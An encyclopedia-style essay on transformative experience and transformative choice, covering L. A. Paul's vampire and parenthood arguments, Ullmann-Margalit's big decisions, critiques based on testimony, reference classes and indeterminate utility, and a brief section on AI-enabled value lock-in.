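# Transformative experience and choosing changes in one's values that cannot be evaluated in advance

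## What makes a choice transformative

An experience is transformative if it teaches a person something they could not learn without it and also changes what they most care about. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include becoming a parent, moving to a new country, going to war and falling in love. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its current form in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, and much of the debate since then among philosophers and psychologists concerns choice. A choice is transformative if at least one option leads to a transformative experience. Such choices are difficult because the person choosing cannot tell beforehand what the new life will be like, and may judge it by different values once they are living it.

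### The vampire and the first child

Paul's best-known case is a thought experiment from *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the first chapter of her book, in which the reader gets a one-time offer to become a vampire. The bite is painless and the change is permanent. Vampires are strong, fast and immortal, and have senses that humans lack. They must avoid sunlight and drink blood, though modern ones get it from cows and chickens. The reader's friends have all accepted already. They love their new lives but say that a mere human cannot understand what being a vampire is like.

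A human has no basis for imagining a vampire's life, so the reader cannot use the natural method of picturing each life and picking the better one. The friends' enthusiasm also helps less than it seems to, because they are now vampires and report what vampires like.

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that having a first child has the same structure. Couples commonly decide by asking what it would be like to have a child and whether they would be happier. Paul thinks they cannot know, because much of what matters in being a parent is an attachment to one particular child, which cannot begin before the child exists. In her view, babysitting a nephew can teach a person how to change a diaper, but not what that attachment is like. Other philosophers think she overstates how little a prospective parent can find out. Fewer would dispute that parents often come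 to care about different things. A new mother may care less about her career, or love her cat less, than she did before. On Paul's account, she could not have predicted this, because it depends on what having the child turns out to be like.

A transformative choice involves two kinds of change together. An epistemic transformation is learning what an experience is like, which a person can do only by having it. A personal transformation is a deep change in a person's core preferences, values or goals.

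An experience can be epistemically transformative without being personally transformative. Paul's example is tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people adore and others find disgusting. No description can convey the taste to a newcomer (one attempt is "vanilla ice cream by a sewer"). Someone who eats durian for the first time learns what it is like, but her life and priorities stay the same. If she is choosing between durian and pineapple at breakfast, she can toss a coin, because little is lost if she ends up with the one she likes less.

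Change can also be mostly personal, as it may be in emigration. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* describes work by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit those of the society they join. An emigrant who knows the new country well could therefore foresee the direction of the change, even if not how it will feel. The hard cases are those in which a person's priorities will change and they cannot foresee how, or cannot foresee what living by the new priorities would be like.

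Whether an experience is transformative depends on the person. Paul accepts that some people change little when they have a child. A prospective parent cannot know whether she will be one of them.

### What expected value needs

Decision theorists usually assess a choice by its expected value. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of an act, puts a number on how good each outcome would be, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates this with a $100 bet on a football team that has a 50% chance of winning. A win brings the bettor $105 and a loss costs her the $100:

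(0.5 × 105) + (0.5 × −100) = 2.5

The bet is worth $2.50 on average, and not betting is worth nothing. Someone who wants to maximize expected value should therefore bet.

The arithmetic is easy partly because the bettor knows what winning $105 would be worth to her. It also helps that she will want money about as much after the game as before it, so it makes no difference which day's preferences she uses. Someone facing a transformative choice may not know what an outcome would be worth to her, and her preferences may change as a result of the choice.

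Subjective value usually matters most in personal choices. It is the worth that a person assigns to an outcome based at least partly on what living it is like for them. Someone who has never had the experience does not know what it is like, so she has no clear basis for assigning that value. This differs from ordinary uncertainty about what will happen. A diner who orders durian for the first time can be certain that she will taste it, but she does not know what value to multiply that probability by.

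Changing preferences pose a separate problem from unknown value, as a case from Paul shows. She describes a person who is happily child-free, thinks of this as part of who they are, and has no desire to be a parent. Suppose that, according to all the research and everyone this person knows, they would rate parenthood far above their old life after having a child. The person now knows, at least in outline, how they would value being a parent. But their present values favor staying child-free, while the values they would have afterward favor having the child. The formula does not specify which values to use, and better information about the experience would not settle the question.

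Paul concludes that people cannot rationally make such choices in the ordinary way, by comparing what each future would be like for them.

### Where the idea came from

Both halves of the idea are older than Paul's book. The epistemic half comes from a debate about consciousness. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about color. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something new. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), David Lewis argued that a person in such a case gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognize the experience, not knowledge of a new fact. His example was Vegemite, which he had never tasted.

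Before Mary leaves the room, she cannot say whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, because she lacks what she will gain from seeing it. Paul does not need to take a side on whether that is a fact or an ability.

The personal half comes largely from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. A small decision, in her sense, is one where there is no reason to prefer any option, such as taking a candy from a bowl of identical candies. A big decision changes a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be reversed.

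Ullmann-Margalit had set out most of this two decades earlier in *Opting*, a paper from her 1984–85 stay at a research institute in Berlin. She reserved "opting" for big decisions that people make knowingly, and suggested King Edward VIII's abdication as an example. She contrasted it with two ways of changing one's life without quite choosing to. Converts feel they have no alternative, while drifters make a series of small decisions and see only afterwards that these added up to a big one.

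Ullmann-Margalit worried that people who opt must judge their options by their present beliefs and desires, even though the decision will replace many of these with ones they cannot predict. A different standard will then determine what is rational for them to do. She concluded that the usual notion of an optimal choice does not cover such decisions, but not that the people who make them are mad or even unreasonable. She also thought that people can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing the decision into small, reversible steps, as when a couple live together before they marry.

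Paul combined two ideas by considering cases in which the experience that a person cannot know in advance also changes what the person wants.

### When values could become permanent

Most of this work concerns one person deciding about their own life. A whole society can face a similar choice about whether to let its values change in ways that nobody can yet assess. Until now, societies have had little control over such changes, because people die, their children disagree with them, and institutions drift away from what their founders wanted.

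Powerful AI might give people a choice about this. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) considers the effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Computers could store a detailed specification of a set of values, perhaps even a whole mind, with almost no risk of copying errors. AI systems could then run an institution that pursued those values, and could start up a fresh copy of the original system to consult whenever it was unclear what the values required. According to the paper, such an institution could last for millions of years if it had no serious rivals. The paper claims only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it, and it expresses more confidence about storing values than about keeping AI systems faithful to them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*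 (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill goes further, saying it is fairly likely that very extensive control over the future will become possible this century, and that some people will then try to use it.

The result is called value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer be changed. Writers disagree about whether change must be strictly impossible. MacAskill points out that requiring impossibility leaves out rulers who could change their minds but never will, whom he regards as a central case. He prefers the definition that Finnveden and colleagues give, which requires only that powerful actors become very unlikely to adopt values from outside a much-reduced set. Finnveden and colleagues admit that this definition does not separate a society that hastily fixes its current best guess from one that has thought for a long time and is unlikely to change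 its mind, but remains open to doing so. For the question of unforeseeable change, this distinction matters most, because only the hasty society has shut out such changes.

Lock-in can also happen gradually, through a series of decisions. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and so on until nobody can remove them. A society could lock in its values the same way. In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, it would have drifted into lock-in rather than opted for it.

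Locking in present values resembles the vampire's offer in reverse, because it makes staying the same permanent. It rules out changes that people or their descendants might have been glad of, while refusing to lock in values means accepting changes that people cannot now evaluate, some of which they might hate if they could see them. One argument for refusing is based on option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices available later.

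People who favor openness usually want values to change through reflection rather than at random. Reflection here means examining and revising one's values through argument, information and experience. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Reflection that includes experience can change values more drastically than the word suggests, because some experiences are transformative.

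### Why the question is sharpest for an anti-realist

How much we should trust reflection depends partly on what it could discover. Moral realists think that some moral truths hold whatever anyone happens to value. A realist can therefore hope that her later values will be better than her present ones because they are closer to the truth, although she cannot check this in advance and reflection may go wrong. Finnveden and colleagues note that if realism is true, institutions that keep doing philosophy might converge on similar behavior from very different starting points.

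Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral truths hold independently of what anyone values or would value. If an anti-realist expects her values to change, the change may look like a loss by her present standards and like progress by her later ones. On her view, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes could settle which values are better. The philosopher Sharon Street made a related point in 2006, in a passage quoted in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), about two communities that use the word "good" for different things. Street held that nothing independent of both communities' attitudes settles whose use is better. Timothy Williamson has replied that both might still be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind, a reply that anti-realists reject.

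Anti-realists need not think that all changes of value are equally good. Lukas Gloor argues in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that an anti-realist can still be wrong about morality in a sense that matters to her. She can be wrong about her idealized values, the values she would hold after reflection under specified good conditions. But someone has to specify those conditions. Joe Carlsmith asks in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* what kind of inquiry this could be if its answer is true because the inquiry ends there. He compares it to making a map with no territory.

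An anti-realist can also appeal to a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. If she wants her values to grow, her current values give her a reason to welcome some changes she cannot foresee. But meta-preferences can change too. In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He did not want to become someone who was content to live like that. Eventually he had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy about it, so he now approved of preferences he had once wanted not to have. Ullmann-Margalit asks how anyone could assess whether he chose right, and on whose behalf.

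## The argument that these choices escape ordinary rational choice

On Paul's account, a person chooses rationally if she makes rough estimates from decent evidence and takes the option that comes out best. The person does not have to calculate exact values or list everything that could happen. Paul argues that someone who decides whether to have a first child by asking what it would be like cannot meet even this standard.

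### Paul's argument step by step

Her argument runs as follows.

1. To choose rationally, a person must assign at least an approximate value to each important outcome of each option, and she must have evidence for the values she assigns.
2. In a personal life choice, the value of an outcome depends largely on its subjective value, and so on what living it would be like for her.
3. She can know that subjective value only if she knows what living the outcome is like.
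4. If the outcome involves an epistemically transformative experience, she cannot know what it is like until she has had the experience.
5. She therefore has no evidence for any value she might assign to that outcome beforehand.
6. So she cannot choose rationally by comparing what the outcomes would be like.

The conclusion applies to both options. A couple who stay childless because they picture themselves exhausted and miserable lack the same knowledge as a couple who have a child because they picture themselves happy. Paul accepts that either couple may guess correctly, but she compares acting on even a correct guess with taking the train because of an irrational belief that the plane will crash.

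Decision theorists have rules for choosing without knowing how probable each outcome is, but Paul thinks these do not help, because a person still needs to know the outcomes' values. Under the "maximin" rule, she takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under "maximax", she takes the option whose best outcome is best. A cautious diner at an unfamiliar restaurant in the Midwest might use maximin to order the steak instead of an oddly flavored seafood dish, which she can do because she has eaten good and bad seafood before. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, can list "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome. But according to Paul, she does not know how intense the disgust would be, so she cannot compare it with toast and marmalade.

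Daniel Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate identifies three assumptions behind the argument. One is that values and degrees of belief are real mental states that people consult when they deliberate. Economists often assume less. They infer a person's preferences from her choices, and count her decision to become a parent as rational so long as her preferences are consistent. Paul wants a stricter standard. She points out that a patient in an asylum who attacks others because voices tell him to may be reasoning correctly from his beliefs, yet nobody would call the attack rational. Her example is a good reason to require more than consistency, but it does not show how much more. A woman who expects to enjoy motherhood because she has always enjoyed family life may be guessing, but she has better evidence than the patient does.

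Paul also assumes that subjective value weighs heavily in these choices, though she does not say it is the only thing that counts. In a review of her book, Krister Bykvist (2015) notes that a person could rationally refuse to become a vampire because she finds it deeply immoral, or refuse to join a war because it is unjust, and that Paul concedes this. Paul concentrates on subjective value because it could outweigh other considerations. For example, someone might want a child in order to pass on her DNA, but being a parent could turn out to be so wonderful or so terrible that it outweighs the satisfaction of having descendants. She cannot tell in advance whether it will.

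The remaining assumption is that the chooser has to work out the subjective value herself by imagining the outcome. This assumption has drawn the most criticism. Many philosophers reply that people can estimate such values from similar experiences or from others' reports. Paul resists that reply largely because of her views about authenticity.

### Why the chooser must assign the values

Paul agrees that research and testimony can tell people things about value that they could not find out alone. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she imagines telling a man blind from birth that green will be his favorite color if an operation gives him sight. He might have good reason to believe this, but he would still not know what seeing green is like. Paul thinks this matters because the operation has drawbacks. The man gets around well without sight, and would probably lose some of that ability without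 gaining enough vision to make up for it. His wife and children would also treat him differently. He wants to know what seeing would be like so he can decide whether it is worth these drawbacks.

Paul also doubts that later satisfaction can show that a choice was right. Suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content afterwards, and experts predict that you would be too. Paul says this is no reason to have one. Because the operation itself produces the contentment, the contentment is not independent evidence that the operation is right for the person deciding now. The example is extreme, since a lobotomy damages the abilities a patient would need to judge her new life. Most parents and emigrants can still judge theirs, so their satisfaction deserves more trust. Paul does not equate the cases, and uses the lobotomy only to show that a human has no automatic reason to want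 what vampires enjoy.

A person who does whatever experts say will make her happiest lacks what Paul calls authenticity. According to Villiger, Paul's book requires an authentic chooser to imagine each outcome from her own perspective and value it on that basis. Even if she miraculously learned the correct value without imagining anything, a choice based on it would not be authentic. *Who are you?* takes the crux of Paul's problem to be that nobody can make a transformative choice both rationally and authentically, because authenticity requires knowledge that only the experience provides.

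Paul's later account is easier to satisfy because people can meet its condition before they have the experience. In 2019 she says that people choose authentically if they understand that the choice may change who they are in ways they cannot foresee, and choose with that in mind. One person may choose the experience to find out what her new self would be like, and another may decline it because she prefers to remain as she is. This version also gives Paul an answer to people who tell the childless that they are failing to see what is good for them. In Paul's view, a woman makes no mistake if she accepts that she would be happier as a mother but declines because she does not want to become that person.

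It is less clear that relying on evidence makes a choice inauthentic. Bykvist discusses Paul's example of Sally, who has always believed that having a child would make her happy and fulfilled. Sally decides against it only because research suggests that she would be better off childless. Paul calls this bizarre and says that Sally gives up her autonomy for rationality. Bykvist replies that Sally wants to be happy and is using relevant information to get what she wants. She would give up her autonomy if she instead had no view of her own and obeyed a social scientist. His reply seems right about Sally, whose aim of being happy stays the same, but it does not cover someone whose aims would change with the experience, because she must also decide whether to care about what her later self will want.

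### Choosing for revelation

Paul thinks people can still make these choices rationally if they ask a different question. A person deciding whether to become a parent can ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become, rather than whether her life as a parent would be good. Paul calls this choosing for revelation. The discovery has value whether the experience turns out to be joyful or miserable, so she does not need to know which it will be. She has the child if she wants the discovery, and otherwise affirms the life she already has.

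This works well for durian, where a traveler who enjoys trying new things risks only a bad breakfast. Larger choices cause more trouble.

Suppose a woman has to choose between entering a convent and moving abroad with a man she has just met. Either would show her a kind of life she cannot now imagine, so a wish for discovery does not favor one over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem and credits Agnes Callard with the point that Paul has no way to value one revelation more than another. Paul acknowledges that some people face two transformative options and says they must choose which kind of life to discover, but she does not explain what would make one discovery worth more.

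Such cases may be very common, because people who choose the status quo also make discoveries. Antti Kauppinen points out in *What's So Great About Experience?* that someone who never has children finds out what it is like to grow old without them, which she could not have known when she was young. Michael Rushton similarly observes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* that people who decide in their early twenties never to risk a transformative experience will have become different people by middle age anyway. If such cases are that common, Paul's choice between discovery and the status quo rarely arises in the form she describes.

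Revelation can also seem the wrong reason to act when the choice affects someone else. A person who has a child to find out what parenthood is like, or marries to find out what marriage is like, seems to ignore the child or spouse. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection and reply that it applies equally to people who have children because they expect to enjoy it. That reply would answer the charge that revelation is an especially selfish reason. Paul also says that moral values should help determine who we make ourselves into, and that her puzzle arises where they do not settle the matter. But if a prospective parent should give weight to how the child's life would go, discovery can be at most one of her reasons. Revelation might still decide between otherwise acceptable options, which is a smaller role than Paul's book gives it.

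Even if only the chooser's interests count, discovery may be worth too little to decide the matter. Kauppinen illustrates this with invented numbers for someone deciding whether to have a child. For this person, finding out what it is like to be a parent is worth 10 points, and finding out what it is like to stay childless is worth 5. Either choice brings only one of these discoveries.

| | Value of what he discovers and misses | Value of the life itself |
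|---|---|---|
| Has a child | 10 − 5 = 5 | between −100 and 100 |
| Stays childless | 5 − 10 = −5 | between 20 and 60 |

Discovery gives parenthood an advantage of 10 points. If life as a parent would be worth 80, he should have the child, since 85 beats even the best childless life at 55. If it would be worth −80, he should not. He does not know which figure is closer to the truth, and the 10 points could change the answer only if the two lives were otherwise within 10 points of each other. Kauppinen concludes that it would be deeply irrational to decide based on the value of discovery while ignoring so much else. He compares this with choosing a restaurant for its food without looking at the prices. He adds that Paul told him in correspondence that she does not fully endorse the claim that revelation is enough.

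Someone who cares more about discovery could use larger numbers, but Bykvist says that many normal people, himself included, do not care about it at all. Villiger also reports that if the value of discovery comes from what discovering is like, the chooser cannot know it beforehand. If it comes from something else, such as having a broader range of experience, an unknown subjective value could outweigh it, just as it could outweigh the wish to pass on one's DNA. Paul has not explained why discovery should be an exception.

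### Does experience matter as much as Paul assumes?

Kauppinen answers that people should worry less about what their future will be like. He argues that an experience is good in itself only insofar as it is pleasant or otherwise contributes to happiness, whereas Paul thinks rich experiences have a value beyond pleasure and pain. Kauppinen asks what would be good about sitting attentively through *Macbeth* if you neither enjoyed it nor got anything further out of it. If he is right, a prospective parent needs to know only how happy she would be, not every detail of what parenthood is like.

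People tend to overestimate how much major events will affect their happiness. Kauppinen cites research by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert on people who fail to get tenure, lose a limb or separate from a partner. Most return to roughly their usual mood sooner than they expected. There are exceptions, such as caring for a severely disabled child without support, but Kauppinen thinks people can foresee that these will be hard. When people can't predict the effect of a choice, he expects it to make little difference to their happiness in the long run.

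This gives some unexpected support to Paul. If two lives would be about equally happy, then even a small value of discovery might be enough to choose between them. Kauppinen avoids this result because he thinks other goods, such as achievement, close relationships and meaning, matter more than happiness or discovery. He appeals to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give its user a perfect illusion of the life of their dreams. Most people think it would be better to live that life than to have the illusion, even though the experiences would be identical. So Kauppinen recommends choosing by how an option would fit into the story of one's life, including one's past efforts and commitments. When the painter Paul Gauguin left his family for Tahiti, he could not know what living there would be like or whether he would succeed. Kauppinen thinks Gauguin could still know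 that it would be better for him to become a great artist than to remain a mediocre one.

In reply to a similar criticism from Bykvist, Paul argues that other values often fail to settle hard choices. A woman may know that her career and a family are both worthwhile, and want to know what each would be like because she has to give one up. Paul also argues that parents learn from experience how much things are worth to them. For example, reading a picture book to a toddler is different when the child is one's own, and this affects how a parent feels about putting off important work.

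Kauppinen's approach will help many people who already know what they want to do with their lives. But it depends on goods whose value doesn't change when the person does, because he describes a good life as the successful pursuit of something objectively valuable. Anti-realists deny that anything is objectively valuable. On their view, the importance of great art to Gauguin is one of his own values, which a few years in Tahiti might have changed. The difficulty would then concern his values more than his experiences.

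### Picking and big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit's argument starts from this change of values, so it does not depend on how much experience matters. In her 1984–85 paper, she uses "rationality base" to mean the beliefs and desires by which people judge their options, and a big decision replaces one such base with another.

Decision theorists can deal with an ordinary change of mind. When someone learns that one of her beliefs is false, they can calculate from her old beliefs how the others should change. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that a big decision also alters how a person organizes her experience and comes to value things. She compares this to the sudden switch when the background of a picture becomes the figure. The person can expect such a switch, but she cannot work out from her present outlook what her new one will be.

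Such decisions are irreversible for more than practical reasons, because they change the person who would go back. She may wish to be her old self again, but Ullmann-Margalit likens this to wishing one were a Rothschild. She may keep thinking about the option she turned down, and may judge the success of her life against it.

Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser had already developed the idea of "picking" in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing" to describe decisions that people make without a reason to favor one option over another. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose an option when they take it because they prefer it to the alternatives, and pick one when they have no such preference, as with the bowl of identical candies.

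Yemima Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, distinguishes three cases in which Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser regard picking as rational. In the first, the items are alike, as the candies are. In the second, the outcomes differ greatly but the person has no information that favors either option, as when she knows there is treasure behind one of two doors that look the same. In the third, comparing all the options would take more time than it is worth, as when a traveler picks a hotel.

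Big decisions are most like the case of the two doors, because the difference between the outcomes matters and the person cannot tell which option is better. But someone who opens a door at least knows that she wants the treasure, while a person making a big decision may not know whether she will want what she finds. She picks, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, even though she is not indifferent between the options the way people are between identical candies. She picks because her reasons belong to a set of values, and the decision is partly about which set to have.

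Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggest that picking may lie at "the very core of our being what we are". Ullmann-Margalit defended this in 2006 by arguing that moral reasons can't justify the choice to be moral, just as nobody can justify deduction without using deduction. She concluded that people adopt their most fundamental standards freely and without reasons.

Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions without reasons, but denies that they have to. People's beliefs are more like scientific theories, which researchers test by their consequences and give up if they fail often enough, than like a deductive system with fixed axioms. Many people have lost faith in communism, or in life on a kibbutz, after seeing where it led. They criticized some of their values using others, and did not need anything from outside to replace them all at once.

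This account convincingly explains how people can change even deep commitments for reasons, but it works best for those who have already seen the consequences. Someone deciding whether to join a kibbutz has not yet lived there, and may judge its consequences differently once she has. Ben-Menahem's argument therefore casts doubt on the claim that reasons can never bear on a person's basic values, but it does not remove the difficulty of deciding in advance. It also suggests that seeing some of the consequences before committing would help.

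### Making the change more gradual

That is close to Ullmann-Margalit's own advice to divide a big decision into small, reversible steps. Besides the couple who live together before they marry, her 1984–85 paper describes an academic offered a permanent post in a country she has never visited. She can ask to teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family, and only then decide. Ullmann-Margalit thinks this is reasonable, although it does not supply the missing standard for calculating which life is best.

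Gradual change has a risk that she describes elsewhere in the paper. Drifters also proceed by small steps, and may commit themselves without noticing. She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who say that a series of increasing commitments can lock someone into a career or a marriage without any definite decision. People who follow her advice have to keep the whole decision in view and make sure they can still turn back.

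Being able to turn back may not solve the problem, because a year abroad can change what the academic and her family care about, so that they judge the trial partly by their new values. Ullmann-Margalit expects that by then the final decision will no longer look like a big one. This could be because they know more about the country, or because much of the change has already happened. A trial is still useful, since one that goes badly can end before the change has gone very far. But some choices don't allow a trial. Nobody can have a child for a trial year, and becoming a vampire, in Paul's example, is irreversible.

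### What the position denies

Neither philosopher says that every transformative choice is foolish. In a passage that Rushton quotes, Paul explicitly rejects the conclusion that people can never rationally decide to have a child. She denies that someone who has never had a child can rationally decide by imagining what it would be like, assigning subjective values to the outcomes and forming preferences from these. She leaves open the possibility of deciding on other grounds, such as moral ones or a wish to discover a new life.

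Ullmann-Margalit denies only that the usual notion of an optimal choice covers big decisions. She adds that a person can be irrational about something only if there is a rational way to go about it. If there is no rational way to make a big decision, someone who makes one is not being irrational. The person can still decide unreasonably, for instance by ignoring facts that would have been easy to check.

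## Estimating an unknown change from other people's experience

Someone facing a transformative choice can usually talk to people who have already made it. Many philosophers think this is enough for decision theory to handle such choices after all. In their view, not knowing what an experience is like is an ordinary kind of uncertainty. A person who does not know how good parenthood would be for her can list several possible values, use what parents tell her to estimate the probability of each, and calculate an expected value much as the football bettor did.

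### Learning the value without knowing the experience

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, defend this view by separating what an experience is like from how valuable it is. People can know that something would be bad for them without knowing what it is like. Most people have never spent a year in isolation in a maximum-security prison, but they have good reason to avoid it. If this is right, Paul cannot infer that people have no evidence about an outcome's value just because they do not know what it is like.

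Their main example, "Mystery Closet", features Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. A funfair in town has a closet in which customers have an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have tried it, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but it would clearly be rational for her to go in.

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) describes a similar case about a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it is glad they did. They do not seem deluded, and they appear to be living more fulfilling lives than before. These observations matter because in Paul's lobotomy example, the operation itself produces the patients' contentment. Someone who can see how people live after opening the box does not have to rely only on their reports of happiness.

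People can also learn how good an experience is by watching others have it. A dog that races along a beach with its tail wagging is obviously enjoying itself, although no human knows what being a dog is like. Most new experiences also resemble familiar ones. Mary can read that Vegemite is intensely salty and savory. If she has hated every food of that kind, such as anchovies and soy sauce, she will probably hate Vegemite. Dougherty and colleagues make the same point about a childless kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts. He has some idea of how much he would value being a parent, even if he cannot know exactly what it is like.

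Harman goes further and denies that parenthood was a mystery to her. She has a sister seven years younger, for whom she sometimes had almost parental feelings, and she had loved a close friend's baby. When she had her own child, the love felt much as she had imagined. This is one person's recollection, and other parents say they were astonished. But Paul argues that nobody can know in advance what parenthood will be like, so even a few people like Harman would count against that claim.

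The argument may also apply to too many choices. Suppose Mary leaves her room and someone asks her on a date. Accepting has a small chance of leading to parenthood, so a full calculation would have to include the value of being a parent. If Paul were right that Mary cannot assign that value, Mary could not rationally decide about the date either, and the same would hold for almost any choice. Paul has since limited her argument to high-stakes choices. According to Dougherty and colleagues, she also agrees that Mary can rationally rely on what the closet's customers tell her. She thinks the problem arises when people who have had an experience disagree widely about its value.

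### Which people to ask

Disagreement does not by itself prevent a calculation. Suppose that 70% of the people who have been through some change report that it was worth +10 to them, and the other 30% report −5. The chooser's present life is worth 3 on the same scale. If she has the same chances as everyone else, the expected value of the change is:

(0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −5) = 5.5

This is more than 3, so she should go ahead. But suppose she then looks only at people who resemble her, and finds that 40% of them report +10 and 60% report −5:

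(0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −5) = 1

Now she should stay as she is. The answer reverses because she has compared herself with a different group, though nobody has changed their report and both sets of figures may be accurate. With these values, the change is better only if her own chance of a good result is above about 53%.

A reference class is the group from which someone takes a probability. Everyone belongs to many reference classes. A woman thinking about having a child might compare herself with all mothers, with mothers who had demanding careers, or with mothers who never enjoyed babysitting. A narrower class may resemble her more closely, but it has fewer members, so its figures are less reliable. She also has to know which similarities matter. Harman imagines a trusted adviser who tells a woman that most people with her personality type, in her situation, have richer lives as parents. This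 advice is useful if personality type is the similarity that matters, but the woman may have no way to check that.

According to *Transformative Decisions* (Reuter and Messerli 2018), Paul has a related doubt about scientific evidence, which is that data on large groups reveal too little about how a particular person will respond. One answer is to treat this as further uncertainty. If the chooser assigns a probability above about 44% to the first set of figures being right for her, and the rest to the second, the change still has an expected value above 3. But she needs some basis for that probability, and she may not have one.

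The philosopher Sarah Moss has used a principle about knowledge to defend Paul. *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew, 2017) discusses her defense, which concerns whether people may act on probabilities they do not know to be correct. In the example, if the chooser cannot rule out that the 40% figure is the one that fits her, she does not know that her chance of a good result is 70%, even if the survey behind that number was perfect. If she may act only on what she knows, she cannot use the first calculation to justify going ahead.

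That standard would be hard to meet elsewhere. Patients choose between treatments using results from trials whose participants differ from them in many ways, and few people would call all those choices irrational. Dougherty and colleagues make a similar point with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The probability that the next object is toothpaste is hard to estimate, but not because of any unfamiliar experience. In their view, would-be parents face the same general difficulty of using sparse or confusing evidence.

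Estimating a change from other people's experience is difficult in general, and a change of values makes it harder. The chooser needs to find people who were like her before they changed, but she usually meets them afterwards. A devoted father may once have been as indifferent to children as she is now, and she has to rely on his memory of what he used to care about. A whole civilization considering a change would be in a worse position, because it would have no predecessors to ask.

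### When refusing the unknown is rational

When evidence is like the stranger's bag, some philosophers allow people to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the chooser can say only that her chance of a good result is between 40% and 70%, the expected value of the change is between 1 and 5.5. Her present life, at 3, falls inside that range, so the calculation does not favor either option.

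The philosopher John Collins applies a similar idea to the values themselves. He thinks it is a mistake to represent someone's ignorance of an experience as uncertainty about a number, because this leaves no room for what he calls rational neophobia, a reasonable reluctance to try the unknown. He draws on Isaac Levi, who held that a person's utility for an outcome can be indeterminate, rather than definite but unknown. Several numbers are then equally permissible, and she has no further fact to discover about which one is hers.

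Suppose someone has never had an experience, any value between −5 and 10 is permissible for it, and her present life is again worth 3. Going ahead is best if the experience is worth more than 3, and refusing is best if it is worth less. Levi's theory lets her consider both options, because each is best on at least one permissible value, and then use a different rule to choose between them. If she uses maximin, the rule the cautious diner followed, she refuses, because her present life guarantees her 3 while the experience could be worth −5.

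Ordinary risk aversion would not explain the same behavior. Dougherty and colleagues say that a risk-averse Mary should not eat durian if half the people who try it quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. She knows the odds and roughly what is at stake, and dislikes the gamble. A neophobe might bet on a horse race but still refuse the durian, because she knows what winning the bet would be worth to her.

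Collins's proposal would not justify every refusal. If everyone who left the mystery closet valued it at between 5 and 10, Mary would have no good reason to consider values outside that range, and going in would be better than staying out, which she values at 3. The proposal also doesn't imply that everyone who goes ahead is irrational, since people may use a less cautious rule. Caution favors the status quo only when it is the better understood option, and Collins assumes that the chooser knows the value of staying as she is. But as Kauppinen pointed out, someone who has never had children does not know what growing old without them would be like. If the value of that life is also indeterminate, and could be as low as −8, then under the same cautious rule she should have the child.

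### Being glad about a choice that went badly

The calculations so far assume that people's reports are accurate. Harman describes one way honest, thoughtful people can mislead anyone who relies on their reports.

Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is deciding whether to have a baby. The girl sees that her friends with babies find it very hard but love their children deeply. She reasons that she would love her own child too and be glad she had it, so she should have one now. Harman accepts that the girl would be glad, but thinks this is a terrible reason to have a baby. A mother's love for her child makes it reasonable for her to prefer a world in which that child exists, but the girl has no child yet, so she cannot use that love as a reason.

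The same reasoning sometimes works. A student who thinks "I'll be glad tomorrow if I study tonight" should study. She will be glad because passing the exam matters more to her than seeing a movie, and it already does tonight. The girl's gladness, however, would depend on an attachment that the choice creates.

People also become attached to being who they are. Harman discusses deaf adults who say they are glad to have grown up deaf. She thinks their gladness is entirely reasonable but does not show whether their lives went better than if they had grown up hearing. Someone can prefer her own life to a better one because she cannot identify with the person who would have lived it.

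Harman concludes that people should ask others for their reasons before relying on their reports. If a mother is glad she had her son only because he would not otherwise exist, her gladness is weak evidence that having a child is a good choice. Her opinion is much better evidence if she can describe what she gained, what she gave up and how she might have lived otherwise. This distinction can change the decision. Suppose that in the first calculation above, 4 of the 10 points that satisfied people report come from attachment like the mother's to her son. Leaving them out reduces the expected value from 5.5 to 2.7, slightly less than the chooser's present life is worth.

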